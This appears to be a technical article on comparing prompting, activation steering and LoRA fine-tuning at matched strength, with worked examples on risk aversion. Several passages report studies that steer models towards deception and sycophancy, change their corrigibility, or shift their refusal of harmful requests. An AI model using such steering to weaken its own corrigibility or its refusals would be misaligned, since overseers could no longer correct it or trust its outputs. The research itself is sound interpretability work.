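# Comparing prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning at matched intervention strength

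## Prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning, and what their strength settings mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token using these next-token probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Over many steps, a model shows lasting tendencies, or traits. These may include sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever the user believes, or risk aversion, which is avoiding options with uncertain payoffs.

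Developers and researchers have three common mechanisms for raising or lowering a trait in a model. Prompting puts an instruction into the input. Activation steering adds a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal computations while it runs. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each mechanism has its own strength setting, and there is no standard way to convert between them. If a steered model does worse at mathematics than a prompted one, steering may be the more damaging mechanism, or the researcher may have applied it more strongly than the prompt.

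Suppose a researcher wants a more risk-averse model and makes three versions of it. The prompted version gets a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, containing the words "very cautious". The steered version gets a risk-aversion vector with a coefficient of 2. The fine-tuned version gets 500 training steps on examples of cautious choices. The researcher then gives all three a set of gambles, such as the choice in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) between a 5% chance of 100 dollars and a certain 5 dollars. Both options are worth 5 dollars on average, so consistently choosing the certain money indicates risk aversion. The researcher also tests all three on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where attitude to risk has no obvious bearing on the right answer.

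### What each mechanism changes

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies the mechanisms by where they act: prompting on the input, steering on the activations, and fine-tuning on the weights.

Prompting changes the text a model is given without changing the model itself. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave several models a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, in which a higher score means more appetite for risk. They used neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts, with five phrasings of each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.6 under the neutral prompts, 14.7 under the cautious ones and 42.2 under the aggressive ones.

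Steering acts inside the model, on the residual stream, which is a list of several thousand numbers that the model keeps for each token and that each layer adds to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token on entry, plus the outputs of all blocks up to that layer. Its values on a particular input are called activations. If *h* is the activation vector at some layer, steering replaces it with *h* + *cv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *c* is the steering coefficient. The later layers then compute from the altered sum. A negative coefficient pushes the activations in the opposite direction, and a coefficient of zero restores the original model.

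Fine-tuning changes the weights by gradient descent. The training program shows the model examples, computes how wrong its probabilities are and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common form that uses few computing resources. It freezes an original weight matrix *W* and trains an addition to it, *BA*, the product of two thin matrices (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Why Steering Works*). With a rank of 8 and a square *W* of 4,096 rows, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in *W*. Wang and colleagues used LoRA to train models on choices between lotteries, with the "right" answers generated from a target attitude to risk.

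When a model chooses between a gamble and a certain payment, the log-odds of gambling are a convenient measure of the effect of any of these interventions. If the model gives the gamble a probability of 0.30 and the certain payment 0.60, the log-odds are ln(0.30/0.60), or about −0.69. Adding one unit moves a model from an even split to 73% for one option, or from 95% to 98%, so log-odds still show a clear change when percentages are close to their limits. They also ignore the probability of any other response. If an intervention cut the two probabilities to 0.03 and 0.06, the log-odds would stay at −0.69, although the model would now put 91% of its probability on tokens that choose neither option. A trait measure can therefore stay constant while the model's general performance deteriorates, which is one reason to test mathematics as well as gambles.

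### How to build a contrastive steering vector

The usual recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. Applied to risk aversion, the procedure runs like this:

1. Write a question with a safe and a risky option, and make two copies. Append the letter of the safe option to one copy and the letter of the risky option to the other.
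2. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Subtract the risky activation from the safe one.
4. Repeat for many questions and average the differences.

In symbols, *v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(*qᵢ*, safe) − *a*(*qᵢ*, risky)], where *a* is the recorded activation and *qᵢ* is the *i*-th of *n* questions. This equals the mean "safe" activation minus the mean "risky" activation, which is how *Selective Steering* (2026) writes the formula.

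A toy example with three numbers per activation shows why averaging helps. The first question gives (2.0, 5.1, −1.0) for the safe answer and (1.2, 5.0, −1.0) for the risky one, a difference of (0.8, 0.1, 0). The second gives a difference of (0.6, −0.1, 0), so the mean is (0.7, 0, 0). Subtraction removes whatever both copies of a question share, such as its topic, and averaging tends to cancel quirks of single questions. A coefficient of 2 then adds (1.4, 0, 0) to the residual stream. Averaging does not remove differences that recur across questions. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations separate by answer letter whatever the behaviour, so the safe option has to be labelled A in some questions and B in others. Otherwise the vector would partly encode a preference for one letter.

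An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the variants but uses the average over many pairs for its own vectors. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the mean difference to risk. One of their contrasts compared instructions to take maximum risks in a card game with instructions to avoid them, and they read the activations at the last token of the prompt.

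### Why the settings share no unit

The steering coefficient of 2 multiplies a vector, the 500 fine-tuning steps are updates to the weights, and "very cautious" is text in the prompt. These settings don't show whether the three interventions are equally strong, and each one only partly specifies its own intervention.

The effect of 500 training steps depends on the learning rate, the number of examples per step, the examples themselves and the training objective. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the same moderately risk-averse target with each of two objectives. On new lotteries, the model's agreement with the target was 83.4% after training to produce the target answer, and 92.2% after training to prefer that answer over the alternative (direct preference optimisation).

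Prompts can at best be ranked by the strength of their wording. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses seven graded system prompts for attitude to risk, with "mild", "strong" and "absolute and unconditional" preferences on either side of a neutral one. The paper numbers them from −3 to +3, but the step from mild to strong need not equal the step from strong to absolute. The size of a prompt's effect also varies between models. The cautious prompts lowered the risk score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 11 points, but lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, the version without instruction training, by about 6. The number of examples in a prompt can be counted exactly, but Wang and colleagues saw no improvement in agreement with the target attitude when they raised it from 0 to 40 lottery choices.

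A researcher can give every steering vector the same length, or norm, but this does not make the interventions equally strong, partly because activations differ in scale. The residual stream is a sum, so its norm tends to grow as layers add to it. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that norms rise exponentially with depth in every model it tested, with different growth patterns even within one model family. A vector of length 10 may therefore be large relative to the activations at an early layer and small relative to those at a late one. Some designs counteract this growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of blocks summed so far.

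Differences between models can be far larger. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance of activations per dimension, within groups of similar texts, at about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84. Moving one dimension by one unit would therefore be a change of about ten standard deviations in the LLaMA model and less than a sixtieth of one in the Gemma model. The steering coefficients that work vary accordingly. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tests steering methods over the ranges recommended for each model, which are 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B, though the two models are similar in size. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, injected unscaled vectors into the Qwen3 series and found that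 the injected vector's norm ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's norm, with no clear relation to model size.

A sensible partial remedy is to state the size of the push relative to the activations. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, set it as a fraction of each token's activation norm. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) sets a target of about 15% of the norm, which takes a coefficient of 20 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 26 in a 3-billion-parameter one. Kocielnik and colleagues measure the push in standard deviations of the activations along the vector.

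These units remove the crudest mismatch, but equal settings can still have unequal effects because the rest of the network responds much more to some directions than to others. Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for seven behaviours the same norm and added each at the same layer of Llama 2 13B Chat with a coefficient of +1. The average probability of the answer showing corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification, rose from 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, although the vector was meant to raise it. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue more generally in *SteerCheck* that, for small pushes, the change in the model's output probabilities depends on the vector's direction as well as its length, so vectors of equal norm can have different effects.

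*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) finds conditions under which a stronger push at one token position approximates a weaker push over several, so a steering coefficient also means little without the number of positions that receive it. Even a perfect unit for steering vectors would not cover prompting or fine-tuning. One can measure how far a prompt or a LoRA update moves the activations, but no single length describes either, because both act across many layers or positions and by amounts that change with the input.

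### The logic of a matched comparison

Researchers can compare the three mechanisms by matching their effects rather than their settings. The researcher chooses one quantity that all three versions of the model have and finds the setting at which each mechanism brings that quantity to the same value. The researcher then keeps those settings fixed while measuring everything else. A mechanism at one fixed setting is called an operating point, and a matched comparison uses one operating point per mechanism.

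In the risk-aversion example, with invented numbers, the researcher might decide that each version should lower the log-odds of gambling by one unit on a fixed set of gambles. The researcher tests several strengths and plots the measured effect against the setting, which gives a dose–response curve. Steering reaches the target at a coefficient of 1.4, saved copies from the training run reach it at step 300, and "fairly cautious" comes closest among a dozen prompt wordings. These settings replace 2, 500 and "very cautious", which did not allow a fair comparison. The researcher then tests the new versions on GSM8K and on gambles not used in the tuning. If the steered model still loses more mathematical ability than the others, greater risk aversion on the matching gambles cannot explain it.

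Parts of this procedure already exist in the risk literature. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), simulated agents choose between a safe option and a risky one whose reward grows. Unmodified agents switched to the risky option at a reward of about 125 game tokens, and agents with a risk-taking prompt switched at 20. The paper then tunes the steering strength until agents switch at a chosen reward. The same tuning could make a steered agent switch at the same reward as a prompted one before any other test begins.

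Freezing the strength settings before the final evaluation matters because strength affects nearly every outcome. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K and on a commonsense test improved at moderate steering strengths and began to fall at the largest one tried. A researcher who adjusted the coefficient after seeing the GSM8K scores could make steering look helpful or harmful. Luo and colleagues guard against this by choosing each coefficient using only neutral text, and they record the vectors before anyone sees the final results.

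A mechanism's curve may never reach the target, as Wang and colleagues' in-context examples suggest, and then no matched comparison exists at that level. A curve may also reach the target twice. Wu and colleagues found that steering effects rise with strength, peak and then decline as the output degrades, so a weak setting and an excessive one can give the same reading, and the weaker is normally the one to keep.

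Most of the remaining disagreement is about which of three main quantities to equalise. The first is the shift on an anchor measure, which is one chosen measurement of the trait, such as the log-odds of gambling. The second is KL divergence, which measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, usually on text unrelated to the trait. The third is capability loss, meaning the drop in task accuracy or output quality, such as two percentage points on GSM8K. Researchers cannot also compare the mechanisms on the quantity they equalised, so after matching on GSM8K accuracy, they cannot use the same scores to find which mechanism reduces mathematical ability most.

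## How results change when strengths are not matched

Several published comparisons of prompting, steering and fine-tuning do not match the methods on any of these three quantities. Each measurement may be sound, but the conclusion can still depend on the strengths the researchers happened to use.

### One steering strength can give either answer

The simplest practice is to use one steering coefficient throughout. *Persona Matters* (2026), which examines how steered personality traits affect short written answers and automatic grading, uses a coefficient of 2.0 for every model, at a layer near the midpoint. Following earlier work, it treats this value as a moderate strength. But activations differ in scale between models, so one model's answers may change less simply because the steering was weaker relative to its activations.

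Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how misleading results at a single strength can be. In the part of the experiment that tried to induce a behaviour, Pinto steered models towards refusing requests and measured the effect on refusal across a range of steering coefficients in two settings. In the chat setting, the model received an ordinary single-turn prompt. In the agent setting, the same instruction sat inside a ReAct scaffold, a prompt format in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The model, steering vector, 200 test items and task wording were the same in both settings.

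A common way to summarise such an experiment is to divide the effect of steering in the agent setting by its effect in chat. A model is called an amplifier if this ratio is above 1 and an attenuator if it is below 1. An earlier paper by Pinto measured the ratio at one strength and reported it as a constant for each model. In the new sweep, three models were each an amplifier at one strength and an attenuator at another. The ratio for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.067, where steering seemed to have almost no effect in the agent setting, to 1.108 at the highest strength, where it seemed to work about 11% better there than in chat. The ratio fell from 10.05 to 0.835 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.011 to 0.905 for Qwen2.5-3B.

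Suppose, as an invented example, that the refusal rate follows an S-shaped curve in both settings, with the same steepness and the same ceiling of 100%, but the chat curve reaches 50% at a coefficient of 4.8 and the agent curve at 5.9. At a coefficient of 3, the two rates might be 2.7% and 0.3%, a ratio of 0.11. At 5, they would be 60% and 14%, a ratio of 0.24. At 9, both exceed 99% and the ratio is almost 1. The agent always needs 1.1 more units of steering to reach the same refusal rate as in chat, so the ratio changes only because the researcher compares the curves at different coefficients.

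Pinto therefore replaces the ratio with the half-maximal dose, which is the coefficient at which the effect reaches half of its full size. To find it, Pinto fits a logistic curve with four parameters (floor, ceiling, steepness and midpoint) to the results in each setting and takes the midpoint. The difference between the two midpoints shows whether the agent needs more or less steering than the chat model. The results for steering towards refusal were:

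| Model | Half-maximal dose in chat | Half-maximal dose in agent | Agent dose as share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| OLMo-2-7B (excluded) | 16.7 | 37.1 | not reliable |

The last column is the best one for comparing models, since coefficients of 2,320 in Gemma and 4.8 in Llama have no common scale. It also shows a difference that the ratio of effects would hide. The ratios were similar for Llama (1.00 at a coefficient of 9) and Qwen2.5-7B (1.04 at a coefficient of 53), but the Llama agent needed more steering than the chat version and the Qwen agent needed much less.

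The excluded row shows how an estimate of the half-maximal dose can be wrong. The OLMo agent's measured refusal effect was almost complete at a coefficient of 30, then dropped to about zero at 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The fitting program treated this breakdown as part of the curve and put the midpoint at 37.1, a strength Pinto never tested. Reading the midpoint directly from the observed points gives a shift of −3.6 instead of +20.4. Pinto excluded this case under a rule that both midpoints must lie below the strength at which the vector's effect is indistinguishable from that of random vectors of the same length.

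The evidence is also limited. It covers eight combinations of model and steering direction across six models, and Pinto excluded two of the eight. Llama is the only remaining model whose agent clearly needs more steering, and its confidence interval includes zero if the fit leaves out the highest strengths. The chat prompt also contained an instruction encouraging compliance that the agent prompt lacked, so the scaffold may not be the only cause of the shifts. There is stronger evidence that the ratio is unstable, because the instability appears in all five combinations that Pinto audited and remains when Llama is removed.

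Pinto compared two settings and a single mechanism, but the same arithmetic applies to comparisons of steering with prompting. Suppose a cautious prompt lowers the log-odds of gambling by 1 unit, while steering lowers them by 0.4 at a coefficient of 1 and by 1.6 at a coefficient of 2.5. A researcher who tests only the lower coefficient will accurately report that steering is weaker than prompting, and one who tests only the higher coefficient will accurately report that it is stronger. Using the half-maximal dose doesn't fully solve this, because half of one mechanism's maximum equals half of another's only if the maxima are equal. In Pinto's usable cases the fitted maxima agreed to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there is no reason to expect such agreement between a prompt and a steering vector.

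### Choosing the strength by a composite score

A more careful researcher tries many strengths and keeps the best, which requires a definition of "best". *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the most developed one. This benchmark compares prompting, fine-tuning and a range of steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In each test, the goal is to make the model work each of 500 concepts into its answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts are mostly topics and text features, such as references to rental services, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about lasting traits like risk aversion.

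Another language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it expresses the concept (*c*), how closely it relates to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*), or 0 if any of the three is 0. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept endlessly or by producing a good answer that leaves the concept out.

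To set the strength for each concept and steering method, Wu and colleagues generate answers to 10 instructions at each of 14 steering factors. They use five of the instructions to find the factor with the highest overall score and the other five to measure performance at that factor. Without this split, they would be reporting the highest of 14 noisy scores, which would overstate how well steering works.

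One of their examples shows how the choice of factor affects the score. The instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. At a factor of 0.2, ReFT-r1, a steering method that learns its vector by training, scored 0 for the concept, which makes its overall score 0. At a factor of 1.0, it scored 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. The prompted model scored 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

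Prompting had the highest average score across both models, at 0.894 out of 2. The fine-tuning methods came next. LoReFT, which trains a small change to the model's activations, scored 0.741, full fine-tuning scored 0.676, and LoRA scored 0.615. The researchers ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, and the mean-difference vector described earlier scored only 0.239. Most of prompting's lead came from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT and prompting were nearly tied, scoring 0.701 and 0.698 in one test and 0.722 and 0.731 in the other.

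The comparison uses the same concepts, test instructions and judge for every method, but it does not match the answers on concept strength, instruction-following or fluency. Tuning effort also differed. Steering had 14 attempts per concept, while prompting had one prompt written by a language model, and fine-tuning used training settings chosen on 10 concepts. This imbalance should have helped steering, so its low ranking on this score is hard to attribute to poor tuning of the steering factor.

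The ranking is much less informative about side effects. The harmonic mean treats its three parts alike, so an answer with a weak concept and perfect relevance (1, 2, 2) gets the same 1.5 as one with a strong concept and poor relevance (2, 1, 2). The formula therefore fixes how much relevance a method may give up for more of the concept, and the choice of factor depends on that trade-off. Wu and colleagues found that raising the factor always reduced relevance to the instruction. Giving relevance more weight would favour smaller factors and might change the gaps between methods. They also plot concept scores against instruction scores across the factors, so readers can compare steering methods at equal relevance. Prompting and fine-tuning have no factor in this benchmark, so each has only one operating point.

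*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench, shows that the ranking also depends on decisions made before anyone sets a strength. In AxBench, steering with sparse autoencoders scored only 0.165, far behind prompting and fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation into a few active features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Researchers label the features and steer with the one whose label fits the target concept. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the labels were poor, so they made new ones by matching features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then tried 20 strengths for each feature and picked one by cross-validation. On several of the sites' topics, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained behind prompting.

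This improvement more likely came from better features and clearer labels than from the individual choice of strength. Jørgensen and Hansen present that choice as a departure from AxBench, which by their account used one value for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier to express. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not retrain LoRA on the new concepts, so LoRA might have improved as well. Their result shows that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't establish that they equal LoRA on the same task.

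Changing how the strength is chosen can change whether prompting or steering scores higher. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares trait scores at the setting where each steering method's text is as coherent as the prompted model's. In one set of tests under this rule, a method that intervenes at all layers and adapts its strength to each activation beat prompting on all three models, and adding a constant vector at all layers did so on two. The methods and traits also differ from those in AxBench, so the rule may not be the only reason the results differ. Still, they show that prompting doesn't always produce more of a trait than steering does.

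### When the trait decides the winner

The same methods can rank differently on different traits. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers from 0 to 100. Their methods section lists prompting, steering and fine-tuning, but their results compare only steering and prompting. Steering averaged slightly higher than prompting on personality traits such as extraversion (90.8 against 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4). It averaged much lower on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1) and on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7).

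Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust dispositions the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of a scientist's life. This is plausible, but the trait scores alone can't support it, because the steered answers were much less relevant and coherent than the prompted ones. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (Llama and a GPT-4-class model). Coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering's 2.9-point advantage on personality may therefore have come with a large loss in the model's ability to answer the question, and it might disappear at a coefficient that preserved relevance.

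Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the order in the main comparison, where steering scored 90.8 on personality and 67.1 on stock characters. When Bas and Novak varied the coefficient from 1 to 20, the trait score rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Here the order was reversed, as stock characters reached some of the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. The paper gives no coefficient for the main comparison, so readers cannot check whether the strength explains the reversal. Public figures did worst in both experiments, which makes the finding about them more credible than the one about personality.

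The comparison uses the same list of behaviours, judge and scoring instructions throughout. It is less clear whether the base model is also the same, because the text names Llama 3.1 8B as the prompted model, while the caption to a chart of individual behaviours names Llama 2 70B.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that varies how specific the target is while keeping its general subject the same. The level 1 target is a broad tendency, such as expressing autonomy. Level 2 adds a manner of expression, such as describing decisions as one's own choices, and level 3 requires particular text, such as the word "self-authored". Each of the three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) has eight concepts at each level. A judge scores concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again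 their harmonic mean. The researchers choose the steering factor using separate validation questions.

Averaging the published scores for Gemma-2-9B over the three domains gives the following:

| Target | Prompt with three examples | Mean-difference vector | Trained vector (RePS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: what to express | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Level 2: how to express it | 3.22 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
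| Level 3: exact wording | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Testing only broad tendencies on this model would make the methods look equal, while testing only exact wording would make steering look close to useless. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, show the same decline, but at level 1 the trained vector slightly outscored a prompt without examples and fell behind one with three examples. The result for broad tendencies therefore depends on the prompt used, just as it can depend on the steering coefficient.

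Two methods can have the same overall score but different strengths. For level 1 personality targets on Gemma, the prompt with three examples and the mean-difference vector both scored 3.10 overall, but the concept score was 2.71 for the prompt and 3.16 for the vector. Steering expressed the trait more strongly but lost some instruction-following or fluency, so its overall score, a harmonic mean, was the same. Any other difference between the prompted and steered models, such as how they handle a gamble, might come from the stronger trait.

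The failure at level 3 is harder to attribute to strength. Xu and colleagues report that the concept score often stayed low even when they steered hard enough to damage the answers. If no steering factor reliably produces the word "self-authored", no setting will make steering match the prompt. A prompt can name the word, but a mean-difference vector has to encode it in an average over many answers. Xu and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee the best tuning for every concept, especially at levels 2 and 3, and their validation set had only five questions per concept. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but closing it would mean raising the mean-difference vector's score from 0.09 to above 3.

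### When comparing each method at its best is fair

AxBench and SteerEval are still useful tests for a developer who needs a model to behave in a certain way. That developer will tune whichever method they use, and wants to know which one gives the best result after tuning. If a prompt produces a strong trait without harming the answers, weakening it to the level that a poor steering vector can reach would hide its main advantage. Developers train these models to follow instructions, which is a good reason to choose prompting as a tool, although Jørgensen and Hansen remark that it can make prompting seem an unfair baseline.

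Such a comparison is fair under three conditions. The score has to reflect what the developer values, since a tutoring service and a fiction-writing service would accept different losses of relevance. The methods need comparable opportunities for tuning, which AxBench does not provide. The final test has to use new questions, as both benchmarks do. The study of 50 behaviours is weaker by these standards because it doesn't show that each steering score comes from the best coefficient for that behaviour.

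Comparing tuned versions can't show a researcher what each mechanism does to the model if one version shows a stronger trait. One experiment can serve both the researcher and the developer if it measures the trait shift at every strength, giving a calibration curve for each mechanism, and records the other outcomes too. The developer can then look for the best point on each curve, and the researcher can compare points with equal shifts. AxBench comes close for steering, with its 14 factors, but it uses a single prompt per concept and a single fine-tuned model, so prompting and fine-tuning have only one point each.

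## Making each mechanism adjustable in small steps

If prompting and fine-tuning each have only one setting, they can match steering only by luck. A matched comparison needs a series of settings for every mechanism, spaced closely enough that one falls near the target. Steeper dose–response curves need closer spacing. Suppose the log-odds of gambling fall by 0.8 per unit of steering coefficient, and the researcher wants to come within 0.05 of a target. Coefficients spaced 0.125 apart change the log-odds by 0.1 per step, so the nearest setting always gives log-odds within 0.05 of the target.

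### Steering: the coefficient and the number of positions

A steering coefficient can take any value, so the main decision is how far to raise it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, suggest a two-stage search. The researcher first finds the largest coefficient that can be used before the model visibly degenerates, for instance by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens. The researcher then searches below that limit for the coefficient that expresses the concept most strongly without reducing quality by more than a fixed amount. For a matched comparison, the researcher would instead search below the limit for the coefficient that produces the target trait level.

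Steering strength has an upper limit because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its output. Once the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the stream, the rescaled result is nearly the same for every prompt, so the output no longer depends on the question.

Below that limit, side effects grow faster than the trait does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token, on a million tokens of web text. Near zero, the increase in cross-entropy was proportional to the square of the coefficient, whereas the trait's log-odds shift roughly in proportion to the coefficient itself. Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples the increase in cross-entropy but only about doubles the shift in log-odds.

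Like other work that scales steering strength to the size of the activations, *One Token Can Be Enough* gives the steering vector a length of 1 and sets the coefficient to *s* times the average activation norm at the chosen layer. It tests *s* at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. These tenfold steps can find a workable strength, but they are far too coarse for matching strength across methods.

The same paper varies a second setting, the number of token positions that receive the vector. Its method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a chosen number of positions. With a prefix of one token, the researcher steers only that last prompt token, and the model then writes its answer without further steering. Full steering continues through every token of the answer.

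One test on OLMo 3 7B measured control by safe responses to harmful requests and capability by a multiple-choice knowledge test. A short prefix kept most of the control that full steering achieved and lost less accuracy. Longer prefixes added a little control but lost more accuracy. The strength for each prefix length was whichever of the four values of *s* gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the original capability score. The interventions therefore differed in control as well as in length.

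The paper also gives a formula for how strong a push at one position must be to stand in for weaker pushes at several. Later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention, which gives each earlier position a weight. If steering adds λ*r* at several positions, the single push that best imitates it at position *j* is β*r*, where

β = λ × (total attention weight on the steered positions) / (attention weight on position *j*).

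Suppose five steered positions have attention weights of 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.25. A single push at the first position must be 2.5 times as strong to contribute exactly the same to the attention output, assuming the pushes leave the attention weights unchanged. In the actual model, across 100 harmful requests, the predicted strength β gave the smallest average difference between the two interventions of the strengths tried. But repeated steering also changes the activations of later tokens, so equal attention outputs don't guarantee equal behaviour.

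The anchor measure can also miss differences in the number of steered positions. One-token and full steering both begin at the last prompt token, so with the same coefficient they give identical probabilities for the first token of the answer. If the anchor is a single letter that picks the gamble or the certain payment, the two interventions will match on it. On a mathematics problem, however, full steering adds the vector at every step of the model's working, while one-token steering does not. A researcher should therefore fix the number of positions before tuning the coefficient.

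### Fine-tuning: checkpoints, training data and scaled weight changes

The simplest way to get several strengths from one training run is to save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Checkpoints require only extra storage, but the researcher has to save them often enough to keep the steps small while the trait is changing quickly. Varying the number of training examples is slower because each size needs its own run. It also changes which examples the model sees and, for a fixed number of passes through the data, how many updates it receives.

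Researchers can adjust the strength of fine-tuning continuously by scaling the weight change after training. If training changes a weight matrix from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, they can run the model with *W* + *m*Δ*W* for any number *m*. Setting *m* to 0 restores the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained one. Values above 1 exaggerate the change and negative values reverse it, neither of which is possible by choosing a checkpoint from the training run.

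*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) scales trained LoRA updates by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, without retraining. For each of 24 checkpoints, it uses separate calibration data to select the largest scale for which the estimated regression risk is within a limit at that scale and all smaller ones. The selected scale was 1 for 17 checkpoints, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one. The checkpoint and the scale are separate settings, so a description of a fine-tuned operating point needs both.

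LoRA's weight change is a product, *BA*, multiplied by a fixed constant. Multiplying the product, or only one of its factors, scales the change correctly. Halving both *A* and *B* gives (0.5*B*)(0.5*A*) = 0.25*BA*, a quarter of the change instead of half. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same error in blending two adapters, where averaging the factors squares the intended proportions and adds cross terms that belong to neither adapter.

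A scaled-down final model can differ from an early checkpoint because training rarely moves the weights in a straight line. Each update depends on the current weights, so the direction changes as training proceeds. In a model with two weights, for example, the first half of training might move them by (1, 0), which teaches the answer format, and the second half by (0, 1), which teaches caution. Scaling the total change of (1, 1) by half gives (0.5, 0.5), which adds some of both the format and the caution. The halfway checkpoint has instead moved by (1, 0), so it has learned the format but no caution.

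Checkpoints are the right choice for finding out what a shorter training run would do, while scaling the weight change is better for reaching an exact trait level. A researcher can combine them by taking the first checkpoint that passes the target and scaling down its weight change.

### Prompting: wording, examples and amplified system prompts

Prompts are the hardest to adjust because text can't be varied continuously. A researcher can grade the wording or vary the number of statements that describe the trait. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that gives the model either one or five statements about a persona and scores how far its stated positions move, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.60 with one statement and 0.85 with five, so adding just four statements produced a large step.

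Putting a number in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. Dong and colleagues also asked models to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25. With ordinary prompting, the text's reading level missed its target by an average of 1.7 to 3.4 school grades, depending on the model.

Rewording a prompt also adds noise. Qwen-2.5-7B's strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% across five versions of the same formatting instructions that were meant to be equivalent. If two grades of a prompt differ in effect by less than their paraphrases do, the researcher can't tell whether the difference comes from the prompt's strength or its wording. Averaging over several phrasings at each grade reduces this noise, but it doesn't make the steps even, as graded prompts for financial choices also show.

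Dong and colleagues get a continuous setting by changing how the program picks tokens. Before the model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. At each step, the program runs the model twice, once with the chosen system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then uses

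softmax(*z*_prompt + *k*(*z*_prompt − *z*_default)),

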